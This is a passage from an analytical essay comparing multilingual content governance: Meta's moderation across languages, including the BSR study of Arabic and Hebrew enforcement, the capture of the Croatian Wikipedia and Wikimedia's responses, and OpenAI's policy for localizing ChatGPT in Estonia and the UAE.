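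If the post goes to a reviewer, it joins a queue in which Meta puts the most severe cases, the most likely violations and the fastest-spreading posts first. This order could disadvantage small languages, since a post that half the speakers of a language have seen may still have fewer views than an ordinary post in English.

The reviewer's language matters more for some rules than for others. About 4,600 of Meta's reviewers judge material such as nudity, which they can recognise in any language. In the EU figures, software made 94 per cent of the removals for nudity and sexual activity, 49 per cent of those for hateful conduct and 11 per cent of those for violence and incitement. A shortage of reviewers who know the language is therefore likely to do the most damage when a post might be a threat.

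A reviewer who reads a post in translation may reach a different decision from one who reads the original. For *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, researchers showed people objectionable and neutral Mandarin posts, either in the original or in English, and asked whether the posts broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking readers of the translations judged the harm differently from native Mandarin speakers. Reviewers' decisions also become training examples for moderation classifiers, so if reviewers keep misreading a dialect, the classifiers learn the same errors.

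The cousin can appeal against a removal. Facebook users in the EU contested about 2.25 million removals of posts and other content in those six months, and Meta restored about 786,000 of the items. That is about 35 items for every 100 complaints, but for hateful conduct the rate was only about 12. The rate may be lower because the original decisions were better, or because the second reviewer misunderstood the same words as the first.

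People who report a post can also appeal if Meta leaves it up, and in the EU they can then go to an outside body. Euronews (2026) reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up reported hate speech on various platforms in the year to March 2026 and overturned 70 per cent of them. People probably take their strongest cases that far, so the platforms' usual error rate may be much lower. The rulings do not bind the platforms, and Meta reported implementing them in 32 per cent of such disputes about Facebook.

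### False alarms in a million posts

A classifier can make few mistakes and still remove more innocent posts than bad ones, because most posts break no rule. Imagine a platform that receives a million posts in one language, of which 0.5 per cent, or 5,000, break a rule. Its classifier catches 80 per cent of these and removes them automatically, but it also raises false alarms on some of the 995,000 innocent posts. The table shows the results at two false-alarm rates.

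| | Standard language | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, as a share of innocent posts | 0.5% | 2% |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Innocent posts removed | 4,975 | 19,900 |
| Total removals | 8,975 | 23,900 |
| Share of removals that are right | 45% | 17% |

The last line is the number of correct removals divided by all removals:

4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 4,975) ≈ 45%, and 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 19,900) ≈ 17%

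The same classifier could produce both columns if it had learned mostly from the standard language. A company that measured only how many bad posts the classifier caught would see no difference between the columns. Measuring overall accuracy would not help much either. The classifier is right about 99.4 per cent of posts in the first column and 97.9 per cent in the second, but software that never removed anything would be right about 99.5 per cent.

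The platform could have people check the flagged posts before removing them. At 30 seconds a post, that would take about 75 hours for the standard language and 199 hours for the dialect. To remove the same number of bad posts, the platform would therefore need more than two and a half times as many reviewers for the dialect, and reviewers who know the dialect may be harder to find.

Without a classifier, the software would raise no false alarms but would catch none of the 5,000 bad posts. Speakers of that language would be less likely to have innocent posts removed and more likely to see abuse.

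### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. That month, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinians' posts, and about antisemitic content and incitement that Meta had left up.

The Oversight Board asked for an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, and Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy and business network, to do it. In September 2022, BSR published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by Meta's decisions, reviewed internal documents, and analysed data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine, including decisions by people and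 by software. It also examined individual removals and account restrictions.

BSR published no error rates. It used Meta's data to check what it had learned from interviews, but considered the data too weak to publish in detail. Nobody knew how much rule-breaking content people in Israel and Palestine had posted, so BSR could not calculate how much Meta should have removed.

BSR found that Meta had over-enforced and under-enforced its rules in both Arabic and Hebrew. Over-enforcement was greater in Arabic, even after BSR adjusted for the number of speakers of each language. Meta's software also flagged potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic. Under-enforcement appeared to be greater in Hebrew, mainly because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the preceding weeks. BSR was less sure of this finding because Meta had no measure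 of the violations it had missed.

More wrongful removals per user in Arabic do not necessarily mean that a larger share of Arabic removals was wrong. If software searches one language more intensively, it will remove more posts that break the rules and more that don't, even if it is equally precise in both languages. But for a Palestinian journalist whose account Meta has restricted, the number of wrongful removals matters more than the percentage.

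BSR also suspected that the Arabic decisions were less precise, and it suggested possible causes for Meta to investigate. Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood the dialect, and its classifiers probably performed worse on Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than some other dialects. Any misunderstandings by reviewers would have carried over into the training data. Hebrew is more standardised, and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a Hebrew-speaking reviewer was likely to understand both the words and the context.

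The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and staff told BSR that Meta did not have enough Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers to cope. A wrongful removal could also affect a user after the fighting ended, because it could add a strike to their account. Enough strikes made the account harder to find or its posts less visible. Meta cancelled a strike if the user won an appeal, but strikes stayed on the accounts of users who had not appealed.

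One of the clearest errors was made by a person rather than a classifier. An employee of a Meta contractor was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta's software then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were widely using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier. Anyone who knew the region could have spotted the mistake, but Meta did not require one of its own specialists to approve such additions.

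### Intended and unintended bias

The Oversight Board had not defined bias, so BSR made its own distinction. It called bias intentional if a company deliberately treats some people differently, and unintentional if a rule looks neutral, or exists to comply with a law, but affects some people differently. BSR found no evidence that Meta or individual employees had set out to harm or favour a group, but it found several cases of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

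Some of this bias came from the rules. BSR said that governments' terrorist designations, which Meta partly relied on for its own list, focused disproportionately on people and groups that identified as Muslim. Hamas, which governed Gaza, was on the list. Meta's rule against praising listed organisations had no exception for their work in government, so a Palestinian could break it by praising something the local authorities had done, while an Israeli talking about a minister was hardly ever affected. Penalties under this rule were especially severe. The ban on "shaheed" was part of the same policy.

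The rest came from the moderation system, which had a classifier for one language but not the other. These causes need different remedies. Better Arabic reviewers would apply the rule on praise more consistently, but they would still have to remove approving comments about Gaza's government. Even if Meta changed the rule, its software might still misclassify posts in Palestinian Arabic.

Meta may still be responsible for bias it did not intend. A company that learns its system affects one group more harshly and leaves it unchanged has chosen to let that continue. Meta's response to the study is therefore part of the evidence about bias.

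### Meta's response to the 21 recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations. In September 2022, Meta (2022) promised to implement ten of them fully and four in part, and to assess whether another six were feasible. It refused the remaining one, which called for it to fund public research on how platforms should interpret counterterrorism law. Meta added that its response did not mean it accepted any of BSR's findings.

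Meta had already launched a Hebrew classifier and begun to require its own experts to approve the keywords that contractors wanted to block. By June 2023 it counted five recommendations as complete and ten as in progress, according to its next update, Meta (2023). It would not report again on the other six. It had carried out four of these by September 2022 and refused one at that time. It had since decided against the last, which was to publish the internal guidance that moderators used.

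A year later, Meta (2024) counted ten as complete and five as in progress. It had replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", allowed more political discussion of them, for example about elections and peace agreements, and reduced some penalties. These changes addressed problems with the rule itself that better reviewers could not have solved.

A company can mark a recommendation "complete" while the problem behind it remains. BSR asked Meta to assess whether it should build an Arabic classifier for specific dialects. Meta marked this as complete after deciding to add software that recognises which dialect a post is in. The software can help send the post to a suitable reviewer, but it does not make the classifier that scores the post any better at understanding Palestinian Arabic.

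Sending posts to reviewers by dialect was one of the five unfinished tasks in 2024. Meta had concluded from two years of data that this would make its decisions on the most serious Arabic content more precise, but said it required a fundamental change to its systems. It reported improvements in routing Arabic posts after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and had more people moderating Hebrew. The other four tasks covered explanations to users, figures on government requests, measurement of hate speech by target, and faster handling of warnings from local organisations.

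Meta later tested dialect routing during the conflict in Sudan. SMEX asked whether Meta would use the system elsewhere, and complained that the company had continued to remove too many Palestinian posts throughout 2024. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 agreed about Palestinian content and wrote in *Israel and Palestine* that inflammatory speech in Hebrew was "running rampant" two years after the study. These are campaigners' assessments and do not give an error rate, but Meta has not published figures for Arabic and Hebrew that could show they are wrong. Meta issued a final update on the recommendations in December 2025.

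### How many people read each language

Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. In 2017, an army campaign in Myanmar drove about 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, after people had spread hatred of Muslims on Facebook for years. The company admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Its clumsy ban on the word "kalar" had not made up for the shortage of reviewers who could read whole sentences in Burmese. More of these reviewers could have removed more incitement, though nobody can tell how much of the violence that would have prevented.

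DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that the EU law requires very large platforms to publicly report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and their qualifications. This requirement does not cover Arabic, Turkish or Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak but which are not official EU languages.

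The table shows some of Meta's figures for January to June 2025. The reviewers work on both Facebook and Instagram, but the user counts are for Facebook only, so the ratios are useful only for comparing languages. The overturn rate is the percentage of automated removals that Meta later reversed.

| Language | Reviewers | Monthly Facebook users (country) | Users per reviewer | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
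| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million (Croatia) | 41,000 | 6.8% |
| German | 635 | 37.1 million (Germany and Austria) | 58,000 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million (Italy) | 106,000 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million (Poland) | 181,000 | 9.7% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million (Latvia) | 367,000 | 10.2% |

Latvian has about nine times as many users per reviewer as Croatian. Three people also cannot cover every hour of the week, let alone a sudden crisis. But languages with fewer reviewers do not consistently have higher overturn rates. The lowest rate across all 24 languages was 5.9 per cent, for Slovenian, which had 13 reviewers, and the highest was 24.7 per cent, for Maltese, which had one.

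The overturn rate is a poor measure of mistakes because a mistake counts only if Meta reverses it. A low rate can mean that the software is accurate, that users rarely appeal, or that Meta rejects appeals it should grant. Meta calls the rate an approximate indicator and notes that some reversals do not correct errors. It reported no Irish-speaking reviewers, yet it had reversed 6.3 per cent of automated removals in Irish. People or software that Meta does not count as Irish-language reviewers must have made those decisions.

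For the second half of 2025, the EU required platforms to report their classifiers' precision and recall by language. Precision is the share of a classifier's removals that are correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts it catches. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, found that of the eight platforms they examined, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

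Facebook's overall precision was 96 per cent and its recall 52 per cent. For the imaginary million posts, that would mean about 2,600 correct removals, 110 wrong ones and 2,400 bad posts missed. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100 per cent after rounding, which is unsurprising when nearly all posts follow the rules. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 per cent for users' content and 99.96 per cent for advertisements, so the platforms may not be measuring the same thing. These overall figures could hide large differences between languages.

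Another way to judge staffing is to compare it with how much people post. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, Tonneau and colleagues took moderator numbers from EU reports published between 2023 and 2024. They estimated the amount of content in each language from 375 million tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos, and used native speakers' judgements to correct the software that identified the languages.

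For the same amount of content, X, formerly Twitter, had 9 per cent as many moderators for Portuguese as for English, and 7 per cent as many for Arabic and for Spanish. It had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian. YouTube had more moderators relative to content for most European languages than for English, but for Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and other languages spoken mainly in the Global South, it averaged 55 per cent of the English level. Tonneau and colleagues also estimated that about 16 million EU users of X, 8 million of LinkedIn and 7 million of Snapchat had no moderator for their national language.

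These ratios are more informative than staff counts, but they do not show how many moderators a language needs. A language spoken by both sides in a war needs more moderators than one used mostly to discuss football. According to the Daily Dot, X reported having 12 Arabic-speaking moderators and two Hebrew-speaking ones in 2023. Those numbers would be very low during such a war, even if people posted little.

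### Meta's changes in 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to tolerate more violations in order to remove fewer innocent posts. Its software would look mainly for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less serious violations, Meta would generally wait for a user report. It also required a much higher level of confidence before its systems removed anything, according to Meta's *Human rights report* (2026).

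The higher threshold should help speakers of languages in which the classifier often flags innocent posts. In the million-post example, the dialect's speakers would gain most if the classifier stopped removing 19,900 innocent posts. But a classifier may also give real abuse lower scores in a language it handles poorly. The same threshold could then let through more abuse in the dialect than in the standard language.

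Relying on user reports makes moderation in other languages more like moderation in Hebrew before it had a classifier. A report helps only if somebody who sees the post objects to it and a reviewer can read it. In a closed group whose members all share the same hatred, nobody may object. Meta says it considered the risks beforehand, and in a crisis it may turn automatic searches for hateful conduct back on, as it did in Libya. That exception helps only if Meta recognises the crisis early enough. In Myanmar, hatred had been spreading for years before the company had enough Burmese speakers to follow it.

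Meta also relaxed its hate speech rule to allow more discussion of immigration and gender, which it described as part of "mainstream discourse". What counts as mainstream differs between countries, but the rule applies worldwide. The limit on what others could post about Poles and Italians therefore changed, whether or not public debate in Poland and Italy had changed.

Meta ended its outside fact-checking programme in the United States but kept it elsewhere, so a Spanish speaker in Texas lost a service that one in Madrid still had. In the United States it introduced Community Notes, which users write and rate. A note appears only if enough people who have usually disagreed with each other find it helpful. A small language may have too few raters, and people in a country without a free press may be afraid to take part, even though Meta hides the writers' names. Meta asked the Oversight Board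 what to consider about a country when deciding whether to exclude it from an expansion of Community Notes, and the Board published its advice in March 2026.

Meta now publishes global figures on its enforcement precision, most recently in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). An improvement in English could raise these figures even if the software made more mistakes in Amharic or Burmese. The EU's figures by language can show such a difference between Polish and Italian, but the law does not require Meta to publish figures for most of the languages its users speak.

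## Wikipedia editions that write their own rules

Meta has a worldwide rulebook, but Wikipedia's language editions share only a few principles, the Five Pillars, including neutrality. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) explain in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* that beyond these, the volunteers in each edition write, interpret and enforce their own policies and choose their own leaders. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts the site, stays out of everyday editorial decisions. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Foundation, write in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that it acts directly only in rare cases involving the law or someone's safety.

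Even the shared principle allows editions to differ. Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" requires an article to summarise what reliable sources say and to give each view the weight it has in those sources, but each edition has its own guidelines on sources. The articles about Orva in the two claimants' languages could therefore both follow the rule and still differ a great deal, because their editors read different newspapers and histories.

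### Who can overrule an edition

Within an edition, administrators can block other editors, and "bureaucrats" appoint and remove administrators. "Checkusers" can see technical data that helps show whether one person is using several accounts. Most medium-sized and large editions have a procedure for removing an administrator who has lost the community's trust.

Someone who thinks a whole edition has gone wrong can open a request for comment. This is a public discussion on Meta-Wiki, a site where volunteers from all editions handle shared business. It can lead to a ban from every Wikimedia project. Stewards, elected volunteers with technical powers in all editions, normally carry out such decisions. But most participants in the discussion cannot read the disputed articles, so they have to rely on the people who are accusing each other.

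The procedure often achieves little. In the Azerbaijani edition, editors used it to report abusive blocks, decisions made in private WhatsApp groups, and articles that distorted the history of the Armenian genocide. When the discussion closed in July 2019, one administrator had lost their powers, and a steward acknowledged that the edition's problems needed deeper attention.

### The capture of the Croatian edition

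The Croatian edition opened in February 2003. Between 2005 and 2007 its founders became less active and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was practically the only active bureaucrat, and newcomers could rise only through personal connections with the group. Another set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them to everyone else. He also installed two friendly checkusers, who are supposed to expose false accounts like those the group used to rig elections of administrators. A steward told Kharazian and colleagues that one of these checkusers later fabricated data to try to clear him.

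The Foundation's June 2021 assessment of the case found that the group had controlled the edition from 2011 to 2020. The group appeared to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

The best-known result was the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The regime massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp". It gave low death tolls from known deniers the same weight as the work of professional historians. OBCT's *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, a press report from the period, found that the entry cited no scholarly literature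 and almost exclusively sensationalist articles from right-wing newspapers. The administrators also played down United Nations war crimes convictions of Croats who had fought in the 1990s.

Editors who objected risked being blocked. An administrator blocked one for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted another editor's additions on gay rights and similar subjects over supposed faults in language or style. The edition had no written policy on blocking, and its page about administrators did not explain how to remove one.

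### Why help came late

Editors had complained about the abuse since about 2007, and newspapers had reported on the edition since 2010, according to Smallbones's article *Croatian Wikipedia* (2021) in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. In September 2013 the daily *Jutarnji list* put the story on its front page. Two days later Croatia's education minister told students to avoid the edition, according to Wikipedia's article *Croatian Wikipedia*. The group kept control of the edition for another seven years.

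The Foundation's assessment blamed the "evident failure" of the requests for comment and the lack of an adequate alternative. The Foundation normally left content to the editors, but this edition's administrators had blocked or driven away many of the editors who might have corrected the content. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to *The Signpost* that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks.

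Volunteers eventually regained control. By 2020 they had removed many of the administrators, and in November of that year the group's leader was banned from all Wikimedia projects through a request for comment. The Record credits the Foundation with the ban, but Smallbones attributes it to the volunteers' discussion. The Foundation's outside expert, an anonymous native speaker, began investigating in February 2021, so the assessment explained the capture after volunteers had already ended it.

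The remaining editors elected new administrators and began to rewrite the articles. By July 2022 they had basic rules for administrators' conduct, but a policy on blocking was still a proposal that October. One editor said he could now write about Croatia's minority languages, which would have been "impossible" before. A new administrator was spending so much time dealing with vandalism that little was left for writing rules.

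### Four editions in closely related languages

The assessment traced the capture partly to 2003, when separate Croatian and Serbian editions opened alongside the older Serbo-Croatian one. Because speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand each other, editors could choose an edition by nationality and political outlook instead of having to agree on one article. The Serbo-Croatian edition became a home for what one editor called "outcasts", some of them banished from the other editions. As editors moved there from the Croatian edition, the Croatian administrators faced less opposition.

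But the Serbian and Bosnian editions were part of the same split, and nobody captured them. To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022, including five Croatian and four Serbian editors. The table gives their figures for the four editions, with monthly averages from 2016 onwards. The last column shows the number of devices used to read each edition per active editor.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Readers' devices | Devices per editor |
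|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million | 13,000 |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million | 22,000 |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million | 23,000 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million | 50,000 |

A shortage of editors made the capture easier but does not explain it. The Bosnian edition had about as many reader devices per editor as the Croatian one, and the Serbo-Croatian edition had more than twice as many. Kharazian and colleagues argue that both were less attractive targets because nationalists wanted a large audience that would respond to a national story. Several interviewees also said that many editors had left the Croatian edition because of the hostility, so the capture itself caused part of the shortage there.

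The Serbian edition had as large an audience as the Croatian one. One of its founders said that at first anyone who kept editing for a month became an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. This gave many people with different politics the power to stop each other. Another editor described the community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. The Serbian edition also wrote rules for removing administrators and let only people with established accounts vote on them. A local association, Wikimedia Serbia, brought in newcomers and outside attention.

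This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on two editions and on interviews conducted after everyone knew the outcome. The Croatian editors quoted are all critical of the old administrators. The differences in written rules are firmer evidence, because anyone can look up old versions of the rules. The Serbian edition escaped capture but still wasn't neutral. An early version of its article on the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica played down the killings, and editors then fought over the text, whereas in the captured edition one side could have blocked the other.

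The assessment recommended that the related editions choose their administrators jointly and consider a full merger. Choosing them jointly would have made it harder for a group of friends to appoint each other. It would be difficult to persuade editors who regard Croatian and Serbian as separate languages to accept a merger, as one reader objected beneath Smallbones's article.

### A code of conduct for every edition

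In May 2020, before the Croatian edition was free, the Wikimedia Foundation's board ordered a code of conduct that would be a "binding minimum set of standards across all Wikimedia projects", according to The Signpost's *News from the WMF* (2020). Citi Newsroom reported that more than 1,500 volunteers helped develop it. The Foundation's *Universal Code of Conduct* lets communities add rules that suit their own culture but not go below the common minimum. Under its enforcement guidelines, communities should deal with problems at the most local level possible. The Foundation treats the English version of these guidelines as the master text, which the committee that oversees the code must follow.

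That committee provides some of the outside oversight that the Croatian edition lacked. Its charter, which Wikimedia's volunteers ratified in early 2024, lets it hear complaints when an edition lacks the capacity to enforce the code, refuses to enforce it, or consistently makes decisions that conflict with the code. If the committee had existed then, an editor whom the Croatian administrators had blocked for criticism could have appealed to it.

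The committee takes only cases that mainly concern breaches of the code or failures to enforce it. The code covers some aspects of how people contribute content, but it would be much harder to bring a case about an article slanted by a small, polite group of like-minded editors than one about an abusive block. The committee was also short of members on 30 November 2025, when Wikimedia's *Universal Code of Conduct/Coordinating Committee* listed eight voting members and eight vacant seats, including one for Central and Eastern Europe. None of the eight members gave a Slavic-language edition as their main project. Some may still read a Slavic language, but a new complaint from Croatia could easily have come before people who needed a translator.

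### A common standard of neutrality

The Foundation turned to content in March 2025, when it announced a working group to recommend common standards for neutrality policies. According to *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies* (JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB, 2025), the Foundation had never before tried to lead a review of a core content policy across all languages. JPxG asked whether the standards would be compulsory, and a Foundation staff member replied without answering the question.

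Johnson and colleagues counted 126 editions with a formal neutrality policy, a little over a third of the 342 editions reported in the University of Technology Sydney's *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025). They counted an edition if it had a page with a title comparable to the English policy's. This is a rough measure, since an edition may explain the principle on another page or have a page that nobody follows.

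Many small editions had no written neutrality policy or just linked to another edition's, often the long and complicated English one. Their leaders said they had neither the time nor the experience to write their own, according to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026), a volunteer's account of the working group's proposal. The group therefore drafted a short text in simple language that is easy to translate. It says that articles should be impartial and reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources. An edition can write its own policy, provide guidelines or just refer to the standard. The draft calls the principle "not negotiable" and says that even a consensus of editors cannot override it.

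Volunteers discussed the draft from 17 June to 15 July 2026. A volunteer called ToBeFree objected that editors would still have to decide by consensus what was neutral, which often amounts to a vote, and that different editions would vote differently. When the Foundation first announced the project, another volunteer had argued that independence protects Wikipedia from manipulation, because anyone who gained control of a central institution could influence every edition.

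The Croatian case supports both objections. The capture stayed within one edition, and the administrators were already violating principles that applied to all editions. The draft would have given their critics a clear text to cite, but it does not say who decides whether an edition has broken the standard. Enforcement would still depend on having enough independent editors.

### Editions with hardly any speakers

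Some editions have almost nobody to govern them. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades. Most of the articles came from people who did not know the language, and many were nonsense produced by translation software. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, began managing the edition around 2021. He first deleted almost everything, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). New machine-made articles kept appearing, and the edition has since closed.

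Greenlandic is an extreme case of a common problem. Volunteers in four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40 and 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These are estimates, but if they are roughly right, correcting the articles would take a small community years. The errors can also spread, because developers train language models on Wikipedia. In a language with little other text online, a model may learn the mistakes and repeat them in later translations.

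Editors who know both languages can catch such errors. In March 2026, Wikipedia editors adopted new policies and restricted some paid translators after finding that AI had added false information to their articles, according to a 404 Media report quoted in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026). An edition with no active speakers has nobody to apply such a policy.

The Foundation's own plan for small editions is Abstract Wikipedia, which its board approved in 2020. Volunteers store the content once in a language-independent form, and software turns it into sentences in each language. This resembles a newsroom's central copy, except that no journalist reworks the text before readers see it. The Signpost (2026) reported in August that volunteers were discussing whether to pause the expansion to more languages or close the project, because they thought it was not ready for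 small editions. The Foundation said that it was confident in its approach and that quality would improve over time, though people who speak each language will still have to judge whether it has.

### What independent editions contribute

Editions with enough active editors add knowledge that a central English text would leave out. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, examined 5.4 million research publications that these editions cite. About 2.3 million (43 per cent) were cited in at least one other edition but not in the English one. An encyclopedia translated entirely from English would have lacked these references. These counts do not measure how well editors used the research, and the larger editions tended to contribute a higher proportion of publications that no other edition cited.

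Independence also limits how far an error can spread. While the Croatian article called Jasenovac a labour camp, the English, German, French and Spanish editions all accurately described it as a concentration and extermination camp. Critics could cite this discrepancy, but it helped ordinary readers in Croatia much less, because search engines put the national edition first and some readers did not know the Serbo-Croatian edition existed.

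## What AI developers fix and what they let vary

Unlike Wikipedia, AI developers usually start with one model and one set of rules for every country, then decide what to adapt. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published its policy for these adaptations on 6 February 2026.

### OpenAI's localization policy

Few countries can develop the most capable models themselves. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), governments told the company they wanted AI they could help build, not just systems translated into their language. OpenAI therefore offers to adapt its global model to a country. As with Netflix's subtitles, a common core limits what the local version can change.

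OpenAI applies some rules, which it calls red lines, to every use of its models. It will not let the models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also will not allow anyone to use them to manipulate people, exclude people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life. The company commits to protecting users' privacy as well.

OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localization may change an answer's language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify any information that OpenAI adds.

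This notice would let users see that something had been left out. Suppose one of the countries with a claim to Orva bans reports that its army has killed civilians. A user there who asks about the shooting would get an answer without the families' account, and a line explaining that the law required the omission. The user would then know there was more to find elsewhere. But a government that bans the reports may also ban the notice, and the policy does not cover that case.

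The notice also doesn't cover order and emphasis, which must follow the objectivity rule in the Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour specification. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". People in the two countries accept different accounts of the shooting, and the rule does not specify whose acceptance counts. On moral questions, a model should normally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but the model should still state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong, whatever the local view.

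The Model Spec gives each rule one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI promises that localization in its consumer products will override only guidelines, the lowest level. Objectivity is a user-level rule, so local taste cannot override it. But "No topic is off limits", the rule against avoiding a subject merely because it is controversial, is only a guideline. Read literally, the promise does not protect it, although another section forbids models to steer users by refusing to discuss controversial topics. The promise also has an exception for legal compliance, which gives a government that wants to change an answer a reason to pass a law.

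OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes on other subjects, such as teenage users, but none to the localization rules.

### Products built by others

Other companies can build their own products on OpenAI's models, and organisations can buy ChatGPT for their staff or students. The red lines apply to them too, but OpenAI only encourages them to follow the consumer promises. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks for the model's opinion, the approved answer argues against affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

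A broadcaster owned by one of Orva's claimants could presumably build a chatbot with instructions to give only that claimant's side, as long as it kept to the red lines and OpenAI's usage policies. The Model Spec says the model should not normally apply such instructions in a way that misleads the user, but it makes an exception if the developer has explicitly marked the instructions as confidential.

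OpenAI holds itself to a stricter rule in its own consumer products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company will never use system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity. This promise concerns OpenAI's intentions and does not guarantee that answers in Swahili and English are equally balanced. The company also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

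### Pilots in Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI (2025) announced in February that Estonia would bring ChatGPT Edu to all its secondary schools, starting with the tenth and eleventh grades by September. The start was slower than planned. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reported around October that some teachers had access but students generally did not. Estonia had also agreed with Google to use an adapted version of Gemini. By May 2026, ChatGPT Edu had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, according to OpenAI (2026).

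The Estonian version incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods, and OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes its prompts as customized to Estonian teaching and culture. A prompt is ordinary text that the model receives along with the student's question. If OpenAI or the ministry published the prompts, a teacher could read them and object to a particular sentence, much as outsiders can now challenge the BBC's language style guides.

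The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are studying how the tool affects learning, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings. These may show whether students learn more, but not whether localization has changed the facts the tool presents. Testing that would mean asking the Estonian and global versions the same questions, for example about the Soviet annexation of Estonia in 1940. The test should include Russian, which many Estonian students speak at home, because an Estonian norm should give them the same history in Estonian and Russian.

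The school pilot also shows a gap in OpenAI's promises. ChatGPT Edu is a product for organisations, so the Model Spec's wording appears to make the rule against changing the balance of facts optional there. Yet OpenAI's policy presents the pilot as its main example of localization.

The gap matters more in the United Arab Emirates. On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42, an Emirati AI group, on a version for the country's government. This version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chair is the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser.

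According to Albergotti, OpenAI was fine-tuning the model, meaning training it further for a particular purpose, rather than retraining the whole model. Nobody can read the result as they could read a prompt, so an outsider would have to test both versions to find the differences. Residents could still use the global ChatGPT, which would follow Emirati law and tell users when it restricted an answer.

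The details were still unsettled, and OpenAI may not have agreed to what the UAE hoped for. If only the government uses the special version, the consumer promise again appears not to apply. OpenAI would have to decide whether projecting a political line counts as manipulation, which the red lines forbid. It has a financial interest in the answer, because an investment company backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. No outside body can overrule OpenAI's decision the way the Oversight Board can overrule Meta's decision on a post.

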